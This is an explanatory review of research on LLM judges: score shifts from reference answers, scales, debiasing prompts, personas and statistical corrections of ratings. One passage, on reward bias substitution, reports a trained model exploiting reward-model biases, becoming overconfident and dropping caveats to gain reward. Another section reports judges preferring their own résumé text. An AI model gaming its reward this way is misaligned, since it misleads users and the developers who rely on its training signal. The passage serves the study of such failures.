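Including a scored example in an LLM judge's prompt can move the scores of other responses towards the example's score. Li and colleagues first noticed this when they used an LLM judge to score a financial adviser chatbot. Adding one example of a 4-point response changed the scores of unrelated responses.

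One test added a reference answer to the judge prompt and stated what score it deserved. When that score was from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give responses scores close to it. A reference answer with a score of 5 changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench, more than reordering or relabelling did. But it also gave the judges some of their highest correlations with human scores, so a large change in ratings can be an improvement.

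Giving a judge the correct answer helps most when the judge can't work it out alone. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that grading remained reliable without the official answer on mathematics and civics questions that judges could solve themselves, but failed on questions that could be checked only against that answer. Guidance made little difference to the results for essays. Six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another whether judges had a detailed rubric, only an answer key, or no guidance. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

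### Pass marks and rankings

Suppose three chatbots have average scores of 4.4, 4.1 and 3.8, and the pass mark is 4. If a stricter judge prompt lowers every score by 0.3, the averages become 4.1, 3.8 and 3.5. The ranking stays the same, as it does after any equal shift, but only one chatbot passes instead of two.

Whether a change in score alters a pass-or-fail result depends on how close the response is to the pass mark. A response far above it can lose several points and still pass, but near the mark even a small change can matter. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of reworded judge prompts, most score changes caused by rewording were one point on a five-point coherence scale. Converting the scores to pass or fail, with a pass mark of 4, removed 58.6% of the effect of rewording on average. The remaining changes crossed the pass mark and reversed the decision.

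Rankings change when a new prompt affects some chatbots' scores more than others. For example, a prompt that tells the judge to penalize faulty reasoning may lower the score of a chatbot that shows its working by more than that of a chatbot that gives only a final answer, even if they reason equally badly. Chatbots with similar scores can then swap places in the ranking.

The number of points on the scale can also affect rankings. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (August 2026) studied judges that scored how well a response fitted an assigned character. They measured how often a judge gave the better-fitting response the higher score, counting a tie as half correct. Moving from a 5-point to a 7-point scale noticeably changed the results for several judges.

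Ties are a likely reason. In one test, judges scored the same response against the personality it was written to express and against the opposite one. On the 5-point scale, Llama 3.1 scored the right personality higher in 55.2% of cases. Counting ties as half correct raised its result to 70.85%, so it gave both personalities the same score in 31.3% of cases. GPT-5.4 did so in only 3%. A longer scale lets a judge separate scores that would otherwise tie, but the judge may put them in the wrong order.

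The choice of prompt and scale can change which judge seems best. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ranked ten models by how closely the models' toxicity ratings agreed with people's, once for each of 12 combinations of prompt and scale. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came first in four combinations and ninth in two. Averaging the scores of three different models, with prompts and scales that could also differ, reduced the average bias by about 35%. Averaging one model's scores across the three prompts reduced it less.

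## Does telling an LLM judge to ignore a bias remove it?

Telling an LLM judge about a bias often reduces the bias but rarely removes it, and a strict instruction can make the judge miss real differences in quality. Suppose a judge prefers a wrong answer about the Moon because it cites a scientific journal. A developer could try four kinds of remedy:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| General call for impartiality | "Be as objective as possible." |
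| Naming the bias | "Citations do not make an answer more correct." |
| Self-critique | The judge chooses an answer, considers whether the citation influenced it, and chooses again. |
| Change of procedure | The judge compares the answers in both orders, or sees them with the citations removed. |

### Naming the bias

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, compared the first three remedies on Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They tested seven biases, with 500 items each. For authority bias, they took pairs of correct and incorrect answers and had a language model add made-up citations to the incorrect ones.

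Yin and colleagues' baseline prompt already told judges to avoid bias and be objective. With this prompt, Gemma chose the correct answer in 51.0% of the authority items, about the same as guessing. A lack of factual knowledge is unlikely to explain this, because Gemma scored 92.8% on items from the same source in which the wrong answers had a confident tone rather than citations. Yin and colleagues didn't test a prompt without the instruction to be impartial, so it may have helped a little or not at all.

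When the prompt named authority bias and included a warning that citations and academic jargon don't make an answer correct, accuracy rose to 74.8% for Gemma, from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude, and from 71.2% to 82.8% for gpt-oss. The effect on other biases was much smaller. The table gives the three judges' average scores as percentages. The scores are accuracy, except for position bias, where they show how often the judge made the same choice in both orders.

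| Bias | Call for impartiality | Naming the bias | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 67.0 | 82.7 | 77.5 |
| Length | 88.5 | 88.3 | 95.3 |
| Position | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.9 |
| Majority opinion | 91.3 | 93.9 | 95.5 |
| Positive tone | 83.8 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| Confident tone | 94.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 |
| Formatting | 94.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 |

Naming the bias improved scores by an average of 15.7 percentage points for authority bias, but only 1.3 points for the other six biases. It lowered scores in 7 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, by up to 1.8 points. Some of these small drops may be noise, because Claude's consistency with self-critique varied from 91.2% to 92.6% when the researchers repeated the position test.

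Some of the improvement on authority bias may be overcorrection. The answer with citations was wrong in every authority item, so a judge that always rejected cited answers would have scored 100%. A better test would include items where the cited answer is correct and the plain one is wrong.

### Self-critique

For self-critique, Yin and colleagues gave the judge its own verdict and a definition of the bias, then had it reason about whether the bias had influenced the verdict and decide again. This improved on the standard prompt in 20 of the 21 combinations and was the best method in 14. The exception was gpt-oss's consistency on position bias, which fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. A separate model trained to detect bias was less reliable as a critic. It lowered scores in 5 of 9 combinations involving biases that its training hadn't covered.

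Step-by-step reasoning might explain some of the judge's improvement, since the critique involved it and the standard prompt called for a verdict without an explanation. But it seems to explain little of the improvement on the length items. Claude's accuracy on those rose from 94.0% to 98.6% when the critique named length bias, but only to 94.8% with a general critique for "any systematic bias". For position bias, the general critique worked as well as the specific one.

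Claude got 106 of the authority items wrong with the standard prompt. Naming the bias corrected 62 of these errors, while self-critique corrected only 28. One question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. In its critique, Claude recognised that the paper was fraudulent, but it still approved the answer that cited it because that answer addressed the question more directly.

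The critique's instructions may explain this mistake. Claude had to judge whether the verdict was biased, not whether it was correct, and to answer "no" in ambiguous cases. It could therefore identify an answer as false and still report no bias. A preference for its own verdict doesn't seem to be the reason, since describing the verdict as another model's changed scores by at most 0.8 points.

### Self-preference in résumé screening

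An instruction can also weaken self-preference. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 human-written résumés from before AI writing tools became common. Language models wrote a new summary for each candidate from the rest of the résumé, and judges chose between the human and AI versions.

Self-preference here is the judge's chance of choosing its own version minus its chance of choosing the human version, after adjusting for measurable features of quality. A self-preference of 82% means the judge chose its own version about 91% of the time and the human version about 9%.

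They then told the judges not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written each résumé, and to "focus only on the quality of the content". In a separate test, they took a majority vote among the judge and two much smaller Llama models that had little self-preference.

| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
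| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction had a large effect on Llama, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek still chose their own version about four times out of five. They may have preferred their own style, which an instruction to ignore authorship doesn't address.

In a majority vote, adding two voters who chose at random would halve the judge's bias. Half the time they would agree and decide the outcome, whatever the judge chose. The rest of the time they would split and leave the decision to the judge. That alone would reduce GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 41%. The majority vote may therefore look more effective at reducing bias partly because the small models made the panel less discerning. Xu and colleagues report how much bias remained after each remedy, but not whether the judges chose better résumés.

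### Reasoning, rubrics and order swapping

*Judging the Judges*, published in April 2026, compared nine strategies for reducing bias, including step-by-step reasoning, a rubric, order swapping, voting across several verdicts, and combinations of these. The experiments, run in spring 2025, used five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

The study measured style bias with 50 pairs of responses that had the same content, one formatted with headings, lists and bold text and the other in plain prose. Judges compared each pair in both orders and could call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. With a basic prompt, the score ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

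Two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This suggests that most of the judges favored formatting more than people do, although the comparison was small and one of the two people was the study's author.

Position bias was at most 0.04 on the same kind of scale, but this test used two identical responses. A judge can easily see that identical responses deserve a tie, so the result doesn't show what happens when responses differ. The study also tested judging each pair in both orders, counting a win only if the same response won both times and a tie otherwise. On 400 real pairs from MT-Bench, this increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's ties from 12 to 54, which suggests that order determined its choice in about a tenth of the pairs.

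Step-by-step reasoning reduced style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. The study recommends standardizing the formatting or telling judges to disregard it, but didn't test that instruction separately.

The study also checked whether each strategy made judges agree more with people on MT-Bench. It made 20 comparisons with the basic prompt, and about one in 20 would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. After correction for this, three improvements remained:

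- Reasoning, a rubric and order swapping together raised Claude's agreement from 58.0% to 69.5%.
- The same combination raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement from 63.5% to 71.0%.
- Reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement to 65.2%, though this result passed only one of the study's two statistical tests.

Order swapping reduced accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark where one response is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Accuracy fell from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o and from 66.5% to 60.0% for Llama. All three drops remained significant after correction.

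These losses come largely from how the study handled disagreement between the two orders. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs and is right in both orders on 60, wrong in both on 20, and changes its choice on the other 20. With one order, it would get about 70 right. With order swapping, it gets 60 right and calls 20 ties, which count as errors because every pair has a clear winner. On MT-Bench, people called 24% of the pairs a tie, so extra ties were less likely to be wrong. Order swapping is more useful when ties are acceptable or a person can review them.

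### The cost of strict instructions

Telling a judge to ignore too much can also make it call too many ties. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested this by giving three judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash) increasingly strict instructions about citations.

In one set of 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but one had citations or similar features and the other was plain and slightly more specific. With no instruction about citations, GPT-5.5 chose the slightly worse answer, the one with these features, 50.5% of the time, DeepSeek 24.5% and Claude 10.0%. A mild warning not to prefer a response merely because it appeared to have citations reduced all three rates to 0%.

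The answers in another 100 pairs differed more in quality. Both were again correct, but the cited one left out a necessary step in the reasoning. For example, one question asked where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers said Coahuila, Mexico, and gave evidence about a group called the Mascogos, but only the plain answer explained how the Mascogos were connected to the Black Seminoles. Two human annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of the 100 pairs and called the other nine ties.

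The table shows how often each judge chose the better, plain answer. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Ignore citations, length and polish unless they add necessary information | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
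| Judge correctness first, then support and reasoning, but not citations or length | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Call a tie if the final answers are equally correct | 2% | 11% | 15% |

The judges mostly followed the strictest instruction, which required a tie even when the reasoning differed. The results for the second-strictest instruction are more worrying because Claude still called ties in 28.5% of cases, even though judges were allowed to use the completeness of the support to separate two correct answers.

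Suppose a developer uses Claude to compare a plain chatbot with one that adds citations. In 100 pairs the answers are almost equal, and in another 100 the plain answer is clearly better. With no instruction about citations, Claude wrongly picks the cited answer in 10 of the near-equal pairs and correctly picks the plain answer in all 100 of the others. The second-strictest instruction prevents those 10 errors but causes an average of 28.5 new ones, because Claude calls a tie where the plain answer is clearly better.

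The result depends on how many pairs are almost equal. If their share is s, and both kinds of error matter equally, the benefit and the cost balance when:

10s = 28.5(1 − s)

This gives s = 0.74, so the instruction reduces Claude's total errors only if at least about three quarters of the pairs are almost equal. The mild warning prevents the same 10 errors but removes only 2.5 deserved wins, so it reduces total errors whenever more than a fifth of the pairs are almost equal. For GPT-5.5, even the second-strictest instruction would be worthwhile, because it prevents 50.5 errors per 100 and removes only one deserved win.

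The wording of the instruction also matters. In a test with financial questions, Claude chose the better answer 91% to 95% of the time when reworded instructions still let it judge correct answers by the quality of their reasoning. Under a version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched, it gave only ties. A prompt that tells a judge what to ignore should therefore also state which differences still count.

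Zhao and colleagues avoided most of the loss by removing the citations before comparing the answers. A language model turned each pair of answers into structured records of their claims, reasoning and missing support, then compared the records. The three judges chose the better answer 97% to 100% of the time and never chose the worse one. This procedure cost more than five times as much as a single judgment. The records may also have largely determined which answer was chosen, because they listed what support was missing.

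Removing citations would be a mistake if the judge is supposed to check whether readers can trace an answer's claims to sources.

### Replacing one bias with another

A remedy can also reduce one bias and increase another. Yin and colleagues tested each warning only on the bias it named, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened. In *Judging the Judges*, step-by-step reasoning made Claude less biased towards formatting, but changed its length bias from −0.12 to +0.06, where positive numbers mean a preference for longer responses. GPT-4o's length bias went from −0.04 to +0.26. These changes are uncertain because they are based on only 50 pairs.

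In training, a language model can learn to exploit any biases that remain. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a paper from May 2026, argues that correcting one bias in a reward model can push training towards another. For example, a reward model might add 1 point for every 100 extra words and 0.4 points for a confident tone, even when neither improves the response. Training would mostly make the language model write longer responses. If the developer then removed the reward for length, sounding confident would become the easiest way to gain points.

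The researchers tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, with a penalty for length:

new reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers did four training runs at each of the λ values 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened responses, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. With no penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty rather than the training itself seems to have caused the change.

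One possible explanation is that expressing doubt takes extra words. With λ set to 4, deleting a 25-token caveat reduces the penalty by 1 point. The experiment used only one small language model and one reward model, so the same penalty might have different effects with other models.

Developers could miss this problem if they test a corrected reward model only on a fixed set of responses. The corrected model may no longer favour length on that set, but training leads the language model to write different responses, where another bias may matter more. The paper proves that no score based only on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or makes responses worse. This holds even if the researchers know the real quality of every response in the set. None of the 30 published methods the paper reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out these failures.

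The paper recommends using the corrected reward model to train at least two language models, or to select the best of several responses from each. Developers should then check the resulting responses for changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. They could still miss a new bias that replaced the original one if they didn't think to measure it.

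## What changes when an LLM judge is given a persona?

A persona is an identity or viewpoint that a judge prompt tells the model to rate from. Developers use personas to make a judge more or less severe, to make it apply expert knowledge, or to obtain the ratings that particular people would give. Each purpose needs its own test of success, as these personas for rating the Moon answer illustrate:

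| Purpose | Example | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "You are a strict examiner." | Scores move to the level the developer wants |
| Expertise | "You are an astronomer." | The judge notices errors that an astronomer would notice |
| Standing in for people | "You are ten years old and like space." | Scores match those of real ten-year-olds |

### Strict and lenient roles

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested severity in six models: GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The models scored 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on several criteria. Each model used a neutral prompt, a strict role and a lenient role. The table shows the average scores. Those for the lenient role are calculated from the reported gap between its average and the human average.

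| Rater | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.486 | 4.285 |
| Neutral LLM judge | 3.345 | 3.935 |
| Strict LLM judge | 2.733 | 3.672 |
| Lenient LLM judge | 3.572 | 4.228 |

Compared with the neutral judge, the strict role in Song and colleagues' study lowered scores by 0.61 points for essays and 0.26 for summaries, while the lenient role raised them by 0.23 and 0.29. Song and colleagues conclude that the lenient role had only about a tenth of the strict role's effect, but they measure shifts from the human average. Those shifts were −0.754 for essays and −0.613 for summaries with the strict role, and +0.086 and −0.057 with the lenient one. The lenient role appeared to have almost no effect because the neutral judge was already harsher than people, and leniency roughly cancelled that out.

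The neutral prompt for summaries also called the judge "strict and consistent", which may be why the strict role made less difference there.

Both roles combined a persona with scoring rules. The strict essay prompt told the judge to assume the essay had flaws and to give no more than 3 on any criterion without specific evidence of quality. The lenient prompt told it to give at least 3 if there were no obvious flaws. Human scores averaged about 3.5, so a limit of 3 could lower many scores, while a minimum of 3 could raise only the low ones. The words "strict evaluator" alone might have had a smaller effect.

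The strict role affected some models much more than others. Song and colleagues measured each judge's root mean square error, the typical distance between its scores and human scores, with large differences counting for more. On essays, the strict role increased this error from 0.52 to 1.20 for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Gemma 3 27B. A developer therefore can't correct for a strict role by adding the same number of points to every judge's scores.

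The lenient role reduced the judge's average error against human scores from 0.64 to 0.58 for essays and from 0.68 to 0.50 for summaries. But the judge's rankings agreed slightly less with people's. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, fell from 0.504 to 0.478 for essays and from 0.458 to 0.417 for summaries. A developer who only wants the average score to match the human average could instead add 0.14 points to the neutral judge's essay scores and 0.35 to its summary scores, which would leave the rankings unchanged.

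The strict role's effect on rankings is uncertain. Its rank correlations were only 0.005 and 0.011 below the neutral judge's, and differences that small could easily arise by chance. When a strict and a lenient judge discussed their scores, the final average was closer to the strict judge's, so combining the roles didn't cancel their effects.

A strict role can change which chatbots pass even if their ranking stays the same. Suppose three chatbots have mean scores of 4.2, 3.8 and 3.4, and the pass mark is 3.5, so two pass. If each score dropped by 0.75 points, none would pass. With a drop of 0.61, the average for essays, one would still pass.

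If a developer keeps the strict judge, a small set of responses labelled by people can correct its overall pass rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* studies a correction of this kind, which uses the judge's error rates:

true share of good responses = (share the judge passes − share of bad responses it passes) / (share of good responses it passes − share of bad responses it passes)

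Suppose the judge passes 80% of good responses and 10% of bad ones in the labelled set. If it passes 45% of all responses, the true share of good ones is (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 50%. The formula doesn't identify which responses the judge wrongly failed.

### Personas and right-or-wrong verdicts

Personas have less opportunity to change a verdict when the judge only has to check an answer against the correct one. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this on five small models, which judged whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were right. The models made 64,824 judgements in each condition, and either gave a one-word verdict immediately or reasoned first.

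The six personas were a strict academic reviewer, a lenient teacher, an industry professional, a logic-focused evaluator, a safety auditor and a judge of helpfulness. The table shows each judge's accuracy without a persona and with the personas that gave the lowest and highest accuracy.

| Judge | Verdict | No persona | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Immediate | 89.5% | 89.3% (safety) | 89.4% (lenient) |
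| Qwen3-14B | Reasoned | 87.9% | 87.8% (strict) | 88.2% (helpfulness) |
| Phi-4 | Immediate | 89.6% | 89.3% (lenient) | 89.9% (logic) |
| Phi-4 | Reasoned | 87.2% | 85.9% (lenient) | 87.3% (strict) |
| Qwen3-4B | Immediate | 87.6% | 88.4% (industry) | 89.7% (logic) |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoned | 87.8% | 87.7% (strict) | 88.0% (industry) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Immediate | 86.8% | 76.6% (lenient) | 87.1% (logic) |
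| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoned | 83.7% | 78.3% (strict) | 84.5% (industry) |
| Phi-4-mini | Immediate | 88.2% | 86.7% (helpfulness) | 87.8% (safety) |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoned | 87.6% | 75.7% (strict) | 87.4% (helpfulness) |

The two strongest judges, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, hardly changed when they gave immediate verdicts. The largest drops were about 10 points for Llama with the lenient persona and 12 for Phi-4-mini with the strict one. Laddha and colleagues suggest that Llama accepted wrong answers if the attempt seemed reasonable, and that Phi-4-mini's reasoning led it to reject correct ones. They also suggest that longer reasoning gives a persona more chance to influence the verdict. That fits the Phi-4-mini result, but reasoning made Qwen3-4B less sensitive to personas.

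The researchers measured sensitivity as the gap between the best and worst personas, which misses any effect that all six share. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B's immediate verdicts varied by only 1.4 points between personas, but every persona raised it, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, compared with using no persona. Every persona made Phi-4-mini's immediate verdicts less accurate.

Stable accuracy here doesn't show that strong judges would ignore a persona when scoring quality. The judge prompt told them to compare only the final answers, while the personas told them to penalise missing steps or give partial credit, so a judge that followed the prompt closely had to disregard much of its persona. Accuracy can also hide a change in severity, as it did with Vaugrante and Hagendorff's long prompt.

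### Expert personas

A persona can, at most, change which of its existing knowledge a model uses and which standard it applies. For example, telling a model that it is an astronomer doesn't give it new facts about the Moon. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, the industry professional persona changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +0.8 points, though its focus was practical usefulness rather than knowledge of a subject.

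*Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) tested subject-expert personas more directly. Six models judged how relevant documents were to search queries from two datasets, one with 54 mostly short, factual queries and the other with 86 longer, more open ones. The researchers added "You are acting as" followed by a persona to a standard judge prompt and kept everything else the same.

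The researchers chose personas by comparing the wording of each description with the query or its subject. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, one expert persona was a sociology professor who studies education. For comparison, they included unrelated personas, such as a designer of nightclub interiors. If expertise helps, the model should match human judgements more closely as the professor than as the designer.

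The table shows how each persona changed a model's agreement with human relevance labels, compared with the same model without a persona. Agreement is a weighted Cohen's kappa, and each figure is the average for personas from two collections.

| Model | Short queries: expert | Short queries: unrelated | Longer queries: expert | Longer queries: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
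| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.01 | +0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.02 | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.13 |

Expert personas gave at most a small improvement. For most models, they did about as well as unrelated personas, which suggests that much of their effect came from having any persona at all. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, whose agreement fell far more with unrelated personas than with expert ones.

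Every persona in the study, including a fact-checker and a professional search rater, made Llama 3.1 8B agree less with the human labels. The same happened with the much larger GPT-4o, so Llama's small size can't be the whole explanation. On the longer queries, GPT-4o's agreement fell more than Llama 3.1 8B's with every persona.

The two models differed more when the researchers used the relevance labels to rank search systems. Without a persona, Llama 3.1 8B's ranking on the short queries had a Kendall's tau of 0.902 with the human ranking, which means about 95% of pairs of systems were in the same order. With the fact-checking persona, tau fell to 0.627, or about 81% of pairs. GPT-4o's tau was 0.937 without a persona and between 0.866 and 0.952 with one. Mohtadi and colleagues suggest that personas mainly make stronger models stricter or more lenient towards all systems, which changes the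 labels but largely preserves the ranking.

The study may understate what an expert persona can do. The judges read summaries of about 80 tokens instead of full documents, so they had less detail to apply expert knowledge to. Agreement with human labels is also an imperfect test of expertise, because an expert may have good reason to disagree with a general assessor. Mohtadi and colleagues used personas to test how sensitive judges are, and don't recommend personas as a way to get better labels.

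A developer can give more weight to models that already seem to have the desired outlook, instead of prompting for it. In *EigenBench* (2025), models judge how well other models' behaviour fits a written set of values. The method weights each judge's scores by how well that judge's own behaviour fits the same values. Suppose two judges with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 score a model 0.9 and 0.4, respectively. The model's weighted score is 0.75, compared with a simple average of 0.65.

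This weighting is based on the assumption that a model that follows a set of values is better at recognising them in others. The assumption may be wrong, since a model could be honest but bad at spotting dishonesty. If most of the models share a bias, the weighting could also favour judges with that bias.

### Standing in for a particular person

A persona can also describe the person whose rating the developer wants to predict. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave models a profile of a real person and two responses to a question, and asked which response that person preferred. They could check the prediction against the person's actual choice.

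With random guesses, a judge would be right 50% of the time. The best-performing model overall, GPT-4, averaged 72.5%, but its accuracy varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | What the judge had to predict | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which text fits a person's known characteristics | 94.6% |
| PRISM | Which chatbot response a person preferred | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | How a person answered a survey question | 63.5% |
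| Empathetic Conversations | How a person responded to a news article | 59.1% |

The first result provides little evidence about preferences, because one of the two texts often matched the profile explicitly. For example, if a profile says someone enjoys outdoor activities, a judge can easily choose "I love hiking" over a comment about watching films indoors.

Dong and colleagues attribute much of the inaccuracy to persona sparsity, meaning that the profiles lack the relevant information. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor hardly helps to predict their favourite drink. Their other tests support this explanation. When GPT-4 was given only a person's location, education and ethnicity, its accuracy on PRISM was 70.6%, about two points lower than with the full profile. The drop on OpinionQA was also about two points.

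People did about as well as GPT-4 with the same profiles. For 300 OpinionQA questions, Dong and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to predict another person's answer and took the majority vote. The majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. The profiles therefore seem to have limited accuracy at least as much as the model did.

The researchers also asked judges to rate their certainty from 1 to 100. When GPT-4's certainty was at least 80, it was right 90.8% of the time on PRISM and 80.4% on OpinionQA. But these cases made up only 12% of predictions on PRISM and 16% on OpinionQA, so a developer would still need another way to rate most responses. The confident cases may also be the ones where a person fits a common stereotype, and using only those could exaggerate differences between groups. GPT-3.5's certainty did not predict its accuracy well. Letting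 judges call a tie did not work as an alternative, because they rarely did so.

All four models in that study are now old. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) later tested persona ratings from newer models on DICES, a dataset in which people from different backgrounds rated the safety of chatbot conversations. GPT-5's persona ratings correlated at 0.43 with the human ratings, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o mini. Even a perfect persona might not reach a correlation of 1, because people with the same recorded background can disagree. But 0.43 is too low for a developer to rely on one persona rating to predict a person's rating.

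### Correcting persona ratings with human ones

Developers often want a group's average rating rather than each person's. Guerdan and colleagues propose a way to estimate it from inaccurate persona ratings and an unrepresentative sample of human ones. They first train a statistical model to predict human ratings from the persona rating, the response and facts about the rater. They then use the human ratings to correct the predictions:

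estimate = (1/N_t) Σ P_i + (1/N_s) Σ w_j (Y_j − P_j)

The first sum covers the N_t cases from the population the developer cares about, and P_i is the predicted rating for case i. The second sum covers the N_s cases in the human sample, where Y_j is the person's actual rating and P_j is the predicted rating. The weight w_j is larger for cases that the human sample under-represents.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 50 and half are older. A developer has ratings from 100 crowdworkers, of whom 80 are under 50.

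| Age group | Share of users | Share of crowdworkers | Weight | Predicted average | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 and over | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

Each weight is the group's share of users divided by its share of crowdworkers. The average prediction for the chatbot's users is (4.0 + 3.8) / 2 = 3.9. The predictions are right on average for younger crowdworkers but 0.6 too high for older ones, so the correction is:

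(80 × 0.625 × 0 + 20 × 2.5 × −0.6) / 100 = −0.3

The final estimate is therefore 3.6, the same result as giving the two groups' actual averages equal weight. The unweighted average of the crowdworkers' ratings would be 3.84, because most of the crowdworkers are young.

Some raters may also abandon the task. If only 10 of the 20 older crowdworkers finish, the method doubles each one's weight from 2.5 to 5, so together they count as much as all 20 would have. This assumes that their ratings are typical of the group.

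The estimator is called "doubly robust" because it can still be right if only the predictions or only the weights are wrong. In the example, the predictions were wrong for older people, but the correct weights fixed the estimate. If the predictions had been right, the average correction would have been zero whatever the weights were. The method fails when both are wrong. If everyone had also been given a weight of 1, the correction would have been only −0.12 and the estimate 3.78, which is 0.18 too high.

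That remaining error is the product of the two mistakes and the older group's share of the sample: 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.18. Halving both mistakes would cut the error to a quarter of its size. Guerdan and colleagues' mathematical guarantee similarly requires the product of the two errors to shrink quickly as the sample grows, so very good predictions can make up for mediocre weights, or vice versa.

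They tested the method on simulated data and on conversations from PRISM and DICES, varying how much the human sample differed from the target population and how many raters dropped out. The table shows each method's average error and how often its 95% confidence interval contained the true average, which should be about 95% of the time for a reliable method.

| Method | PRISM error (1–100 scale) | PRISM intervals correct | DICES error (1–4 scale) | DICES intervals correct |
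|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona ratings alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Human sample alone | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| RePPI | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

RePPI, an earlier method, also combines the two kinds of rating but assumes that the human sample is representative. On DICES, the doubly robust intervals were nearly twice as wide as RePPI's, which partly explains their better coverage, but the estimates were also closer to the truth. When the researchers calculated the weights by estimating the difference between populations and the drop-out rate separately and dividing one by the other, only 32% of the DICES intervals contained the true value. Estimating the ratio directly raised this to 86%.

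The table doesn't show how inaccurate real personas are. In the PRISM test, GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings, and the researchers made the persona ratings by adding errors to them, including a systematic shift. They therefore built in most of the 10-point error for personas alone. DICES had real human ratings, and the researchers also tested personas from four actual models on it. The doubly robust method still produced correct intervals more often than RePPI with every model, and it did better when the personas' ratings correlated more strongly with people's.

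The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate a response the same way in both populations. In the example, older crowdworkers may be more used to chatbots than the older people who will use this one. If they give higher ratings for that reason, the estimate of 3.6 will be too high, and we can't detect the error from the crowdworkers' ratings alone.

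## What does asking for a reasonable user's verdict measure?

Some judge prompts ask how "a reasonable user" would rate a response. This can mean how most users would rate it, or how users ought to rate it if they thought carefully. The same response can get different ratings under the two readings.

Suppose a user writes, "My friend cancelled dinner an hour before, for the second time this month. Is she a bad friend?" The AI responds, "I'm sorry, that hurts. She clearly doesn't value your time, and you deserve better."

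| Reading | Possible rating | How to check the rating |
|---|---|---|
| What most users would say | 4 out of 5, because the response is warm and takes the user's side | Ask a representative sample of users |
| What users ought to say | 2 out of 5, because it blames the friend without knowing why she cancelled | Compare it with a standard that someone has to choose and defend |

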